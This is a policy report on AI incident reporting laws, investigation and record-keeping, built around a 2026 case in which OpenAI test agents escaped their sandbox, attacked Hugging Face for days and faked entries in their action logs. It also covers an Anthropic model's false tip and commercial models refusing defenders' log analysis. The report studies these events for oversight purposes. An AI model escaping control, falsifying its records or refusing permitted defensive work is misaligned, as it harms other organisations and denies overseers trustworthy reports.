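*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of proposals based on nuclear power and aviation, found that several authors would go further and favour a single outside body with a clear mandate for audits or incident response. If one body did both jobs, the arrangement would lose one of the main advantages of the aviation model, because the body might have to investigate a failure in a system it had approved. In both Australia and Spain, the regulators' own records came into question after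 an outage.

The investigators would also need data and technical help. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that governments require companies to keep and share key data about incidents and train people who can trace their causes. A law professor or a former telecoms regulator could lead a review of an AI incident, but would depend on the company's staff to explain what the agents had done.

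Protection from liability is harder to defend. California used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, which may make other companies more reluctant to follow Anthropic in searching for incidents and publishing what they find. But California's case is largely about whether OpenAI misled the public, and a rule that protected everything a company disclosed could also protect false assurances. A rule modeled on aviation would protect what people tell the accident investigator and leave public statements open to challenge.

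Some proposals favour a wide inquiry over an accident investigation. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, urges the government to examine systemic failures with the aim of regulating. The two kinds of inquiry could run side by side, as they do after an air crash, if the accident investigators keep their own staff and powers.

### Where AI differs from phone networks and grids

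US phone companies must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a major outage, file a first report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. After the Hugging Face break-in, no specialist regulator in the United States had a settled right to investigate OpenAI. Officials either sent letters that the company could ignore or used general consumer law, which shifted attention from the test to OpenAI's public statements. The inquiries also hardly widened to cover regulators' own supervision, because there was no AI regulator to examine. A specialist regulator would not guarantee a quick or narrow inquiry, since ACMA took a year to announce its findings on the 2023 Optus outage and came under scrutiny itself.

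AI companies also control more of the evidence than telecom and power operators do. Operators keep most of the records of an outage, but a failure also leaves evidence elsewhere. In North Macedonia, measurements from neighbouring grids helped to replace the data MEPSO had lost. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face's server logs and the agents' posts on a German website also provided outside evidence. But only OpenAI had the instructions it had given the agents and the agents' written reasoning, and it decided how much outsiders could see.

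The records may be misleading. OpenAI's agents faked some of theirs, and Anthropic at first put too much trust in what Claude had written about its own beliefs. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot change, and evidence from other systems to check them against.

A company can also change or withdraw an AI model before an inquiry reports. OpenAI withdrew the research model behind most of the attack within two weeks of the break-in and released a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, within two months. Official inquiries into the outages usually took between four months and a year, so recommendations about a particular model might arrive after the company has stopped using it.

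This problem is easier to solve with an AI model than with a burnt transformer, because a company can store an exact copy of the model and run it again under the same conditions, or change one detail to see what difference it makes. Anthropic did something close to this when it repeated a test with clearer signs that the systems were real. Investigators can do the same only if the company keeps the model and gives them access. Even after the model is gone, it still matters who saw an alert and who approved restarting a test.

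## What AI developers and deployers should prepare

California, New York and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents, but they cover few companies and require far less than US officials demanded of OpenAI. A company that prepared only to comply with these laws would struggle to answer most of the questions in the 2026 inquiries.

### Reporting duties and deadlines

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Position in early December 2026 |
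|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
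| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Report serious incidents without undue delay | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | In effect postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December, then set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | Voluntary |

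SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires them to report qualifying incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for failing to report, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the developer has no duty to tell the public.

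New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. They will contain the same four items as in California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The firm's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

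New York's deadline is shorter than California's but may start later. According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the 72 hours run from when a company determines that an incident has occurred. A company that saw a warning in May but did not recognise it as an incident until July could count from July, so a regulator may well dispute when the company recognised it.

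OpenAI has already filed a report under the EU's rules. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had received one about the German website where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it came "without undue delay". A code of practice that OpenAI has signed is more specific, with five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to people, property or the environment. The Next Web pointed out two gaps:

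- An incident that causes no measurable harm has no clear deadline.
- Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can also be fined for giving the Commission incomplete answers. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can demand information and technical documents, and according to Nemko Digital it has begun to do so.

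Article 73's reporting duty covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The European Commission (2025) treated it separately from Article 55 in its draft guidance. In 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, but because it applies only to high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect before those dates. The same reform sends some incident reports to the AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

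The White House accord had no dates when the companies signed it in September. The administration published them on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Besides the safety team and the auditor, each company promised a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The promises also include protections against AI unintentionally reaching other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

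The government's AI task force has also told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that an Anthropic model prompted the task force's first action by submitting visa applications during testing.

### Whether SB 53 covered the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

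- someone obtains, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

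The first three do not fit, because the break-in injured nobody and did limited damage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a few days after OpenAI's admission. They noted that laws in New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer matters beyond California.

In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports of 26 August showed that they had faked entries in the records of their own actions, which makes deception much easier to argue. The law's exception for tests probably does not apply, because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED described the exception too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

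The last condition is the hardest to meet. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the law's list of catastrophic conduct. But the incident must also show a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and Arnold and Llerena thought an intrusion that did so little harm was too remote from that. One could reply that hundreds of agents attacked another company for three days before OpenAI noticed, and that the next target might be a hospital. That argument depends on a prediction about later models, and the law does not make clear how much prediction it allows.

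The state decided that no report was due. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He was probably right on the facts known then, but evidence of faked records became public 16 days later. Given that evidence, a cautious company would have had good reason to report the break-in, although the law still did not clearly require it.

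Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, its report would have contained little information. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, three weeks before the fullest accounts came out. The law allows amended reports but does not require them. The four items a report must include cover none of what Arnold and Llerena said investigators would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents had, and how long OpenAI took to detect the breach.

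The law may become stricter. OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models during development, according to Fortune (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, the inquiries are a better guide than the law to what a company should have ready.

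### Records of what the AI did

Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records, but the transcripts lacked timestamps for the agents' actions and included faked entries. Developers should therefore log their agents' actions on a system the agents cannot write to, with timestamps from one synchronised clock. The log should cover the commands an agent runs as well as its written reasoning, because Anthropic had to revise an explanation that relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

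Investigators also need to know the conditions under which the agent acted. For each test or deployment, the developer should keep:

- the exact prompt and settings;
- the systems and accounts the agent could use;
- which safeguards and monitors staff had switched off, and who approved this;
- a copy of the model version, so that someone can repeat the run after the company has withdrawn the model.

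Companies routinely delete logs to save money and protect users' privacy. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet around 26 May but didn't connect OpenAI with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, eight weeks later. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the May records before it understood why they mattered. Companies that delete logs need a rule on who can suspend deletion, and that person should be able to do so on a suspicion.

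### Warnings, earlier incidents and old promises

Much of the criticism of OpenAI concerned the gap between seeing a warning sign and understanding it. OpenAI's technical report covers the events of May and early July under a separate heading from the break-in. A working timeline should also give four times for every warning: when a system recorded it, when a person first saw it, when someone understood it, and when that person told somebody who could act. If nobody saw the warning for a long time, that suggests a problem with monitoring. If staff saw it but took weeks to understand it, they may have lacked training or context.

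Each entry should also record when it was written. Investigators could not establish this for a crucial FirstEnergy log entry in 2003. Staff should add corrections as new entries and leave the old ones in place. The same timeline would help with the reporting laws, because California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident and New York's from the determination that one occurred.

Members of Congress asked OpenAI how often its models had exceeded their limits in the past year. California later said that OpenAI had admitted to far more losses of control in private than in public. A register of incidents should therefore start with a written definition of what counts, include near misses, and give separate totals for incidents and the organisations they affected. It should also state which records staff searched, because Anthropic's first look-back review missed a break-in outside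 the tests it had checked.

Australian senators asked whether anyone had carried out the recommendations that followed the 2023 Optus outage. Officials counted most of them as complete, although some of the new rules had not taken effect when emergency calls failed again. A company should record who is responsible for each recommendation it accepts, when the change took effect and when someone last tested it. It should also list any work it postpones and the reason for each delay. National Grid had a reason each time it put off maintenance at North Hyde, but it did not consider the delays together with the broken fire suppression system.

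### Protecting staff who raise concerns

SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously. The company must update them every month on its investigation and show the reports each quarter to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These rules protect only staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and they cover only catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. Other staff could still appear on the list of names that Alabama demanded.

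Developers can open the anonymous channel to all staff and all safety concerns. If the company never learns who wrote a report, it has no name to hand over. If it needs the name to follow up, it can store the name apart from the report, where only a few people who do not manage the author can see it. The company has to decide whether to keep names before a subpoena arrives, because deleting them afterwards could count as destroying evidence. A court could still order the company to disclose names stored separately, so managers should tell staff what an investigator could obtain.

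### First notices and first figures

Optus sent its first notice of the 2025 emergency-call failure to an address the government had replaced. A contact list should give a role, a name and a second means of contact for each regulator and emergency service, and staff should test it regularly. A developer covered by the reporting laws also needs contact details for California's emergency office, the new office in New York and the EU's AI Office.

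Victims are harder to list in advance, because an AI agent can harm an organisation that has never dealt with the company. Philadelphia police heard about Claude's false tip 81 days after it arrived. A company can set itself a deadline for notifying each victim, starting when it identifies them. After its July search, Anthropic took three days.

Optus also reported only 10 failed calls at first, which was far too low. The company would have done better to say what it had counted and what it had not yet checked, for example: "We have found 10 failed calls in one system. We have not checked the others and expect a fuller count in 12 hours." A European Commission spokesman said incident reports must be "quite precise and accurate about the measures" a company intends to take. That is difficult on the first day, so an early notice should separate steps already taken from those still under discussion.

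### Outside investigators and redactions

OpenAI agreed terms with its outside reviewers after the break-in, when it had the most reason to limit them. A developer could settle the main terms in advance:

- who can call in investigators, which should include the board as well as the chief executive;
- a minimum period of records, starting from the first known warning;
- interviews with the staff who handled the alerts and approved restarts;
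- a budget, security clearance for the investigators and enough time;
- a published list of any subjects the company has excluded.

When safeguards fail at one of the six companies that must hire auditors by 31 December, a firm other than the company's auditor should investigate. An auditor that had approved the safeguards would be judging its own work.

SB 53 has a workable rule for redactions, though it covers only the documents the law requires developers to publish. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A company could apply the same rule to its incident reports and commit to not redacting figures on harm to people outside the company. The published report on the Rogers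 outage in Canada left out the share of 911 calls that got through. Someone who did not manage the incident should decide each redaction, because those involved have an interest in removing their own mistakes.

### What deployers need

Deployers cannot keep a copy of their supplier's model and may have little access to its logs, so they will hold different records from the supplier. Investigators will ask for those records too.

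| Subject | What the developer or supplier should have | What the deployer should have |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's actions | Prompts, reasoning, commands and model version | Its own instructions, the agent's permissions, and changes the agent made in its systems |
| Warnings | Alerts, and notes by on-call staff | Complaints from customers and reports from front-line staff |
| Earlier incidents | Faults in its tests and at any customer | Faults at its own sites, and every notice from the supplier |
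| Stopping the AI | A way to halt a run or withdraw a model | A way to cut off the agent's access without the supplier's help |

Every deployer needs a fallback and should measure how long staff take to start working by hand and how many cases an hour they can handle. Heathrow's fallback took 10 to 12 hours to put in place, and Waymo's remote staff could not answer requests as quickly as they came in.

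The fallback should not share the weakness that stopped the main service. Forkast reports that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the logs of the July attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that they could use without those restrictions. A second commercial model with similar safeguards might also have refused.

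The contract with the supplier should settle who provides the evidence. Heathrow and its electricity supplier disagreed in public about what their contract promised. For an AI service, the contract should cover:

- how soon the supplier must report a fault, including one it finds at another customer;
- which logs and prompts it keeps, for how long, and how quickly it hands them over;
- notice before it changes the model or its instructions;
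- the deployer's right to pass records to a regulator.

Without the last clause, a supplier might treat its logs as confidential, as some Spanish power companies did with their data after the 2025 blackout.

Someone on every shift should have the authority to switch the AI off without asking the supplier or a senior manager. Heathrow's chief executive was asleep when the airport decided to close, but his deputy already had the authority to make that decision.

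In the EU, a deployer should also check whether it counts as a provider, because providers have the heaviest reporting duties. According to DLA Piper (2025), providers include organisations that have a system developed for them or substantially modify one.

### A scheduling agent that fails for nine hours

Suppose a group of six hospitals in one US state uses an AI agent to book, move and cancel outpatient appointments. The group bought the agent from a small software company, which runs it on a large developer's model. This hypothetical case raises questions similar to those in the real inquiries.

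| Time on day 1 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 06:00 | After the supplier changes its instructions overnight, the agent starts cancelling follow-up appointments as duplicates, about 200 an hour |
| 07:20 | A receptionist meets three patients whose appointments have vanished and rebooks them |
| 09:10 | The help desk has 14 complaints and asks the supplier, which sees no fault |
| 11:30 | A clinic manager compares the complaints and realises that the agent is cancelling appointments |
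| 11:40 | IT staff ask the supplier to stop the agent, because nobody on duty may cut off its access |
| 15:00 | The supplier stops the agent |
| 16:00 | The group tells reporters that about 150 appointments are affected, a figure based on complaints |

The agent wrongly cancelled about 1,800 appointments in nine hours. The group's 12 booking clerks can together handle 120 changes an hour. With the agent off, ordinary bookings take up 90 of these, which leaves 30 an hour for the lost appointments. Clearing the backlog takes 60 hours, or eight working days of seven and a half hours. If the clinic manager had been able to switch the agent off at 11:30, it would have cancelled about 1,100 appointments, and the clerks could have cleared the backlog in about five days.

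One patient whose heart check-up was cancelled is admitted as an emergency on day 4. The questions then widen.

| When | Who asks | Question | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | State health department | Which patients lost appointments, and who has phoned them? | The agent's changes in the booking system, sorted by urgency |
| Day 5 | Reporters | Why did 150 become 1,800? | A first notice explaining that the group had counted only complaints |
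| Week 3 | Health department | Had this happened before? | The register, which lists 40 wrong cancellations at one clinic in the spring |
| Week 6 | Health department | Did the hospitals know that the supplier had changed the instructions? | The supplier's change notices and its log of versions |
| Month 3 | State attorney general | Did the group tell patients that a person checked every cancellation? | Public statements, and the agent's settings on the day |
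| Month 4 | Committee of the state legislature | Why did the board cut the number of clerks, and did staff object? | Board papers and staff concerns |
| Month 5 | The same committee | Which other hospitals use this agent, and why had the health department never inspected it? | The supplier's notices to its other customers |
| Month 6 | The same committee, in its report | Should every hospital that uses such an agent have a tested fallback? | The group's capacity figures and the status of its own fixes |

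California's and New York's AI laws apply to developers, so they would not require the hospital group to report the failure. The health department learns of it from patients. The group also cannot answer the week 6 question alone, because the supplier holds the evidence. If the contract does not cover logs, the group may wait weeks for them while its own account of the failure is already public.

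Good records would not settle every question in the group's favor. If its website promised that a person checked each cancellation, the settings would show that the promise was false.

### Does keeping records increase legal risk?

Lawyers may object that a register of incidents and a file of staff warnings could help an opponent build a case against the company. There is some evidence for this, since California used OpenAI's disclosures against it and National Grid's maintenance records helped to start Ofgem's case. A company that records a hazard and then ignores it may be worse off in court than one that never recorded it.

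But much of the evidence exists anyway. Hugging Face had its own server logs, and the 2003 investigators had recordings of control-room calls. The states that wrote to OpenAI warned of court sanctions if records disappeared. Records can also support a defence. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time. To rely on that exemption, a company would need to show what it knew when it made the statement.

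The reporting laws give companies some protection. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, although officials can pass them to legislators and the federal government. In New York, a company can limit its liability by explaining what was outside its control, according to Berman and Oberfield. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that hold back. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that the law does not punish those that look hardest for problems. Until such rules exist, careful record-keeping creates legal risk, mainly for companies that do not act on what they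 record.

### Can small deployers afford it?

The most expensive preparations fall to developers. A small deployer, such as a dental practice with a booking chatbot, cannot hire investigators and has no model to store. It mostly needs a page of contacts, a person who can switch the chatbot off, a paper diary for when the chatbot fails, and a list of past faults. It can also save the chatbot's settings whenever it changes them.

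A small customer usually has to accept a supplier's standard contract terms, but it can still choose a supplier that lets customers download their logs, and download them every month. Lawmakers already make some allowance for size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's 2026 reform adjusts its penalty caps for companies with fewer than 750 staff that also meet a financial limit. Investigators are unlikely to expect as much from a dentist as from a hospital group, especially if the chatbot's failure hurt nobody.

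### Keeping preparation from becoming paperwork

Heathrow had a written plan for losing one of its power supplies, but NESO found no evidence that it had rehearsed a sudden loss. The new AI rules could also leave companies with written plans that they have never tested. At the August hearing on SB 53, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The six companies in the White House accord can keep their first promise about auditors by signing a contract, whether or not the auditors find anything.

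Short, unannounced exercises are a better check than a longer plan. Every few months, someone outside the team could pick an hour from the past month and ask staff to reconstruct what one agent did and which version of the model it used. They could also phone every number on the contact list and ask the night shift to switch the agent off. The company should record how long each task took and report the times to its board. Optus now has a similar figure for how long it takes to find callers whose emergency calls have failed. Managers can drop any form that nobody used in two or three exercises, unless a law requires it.
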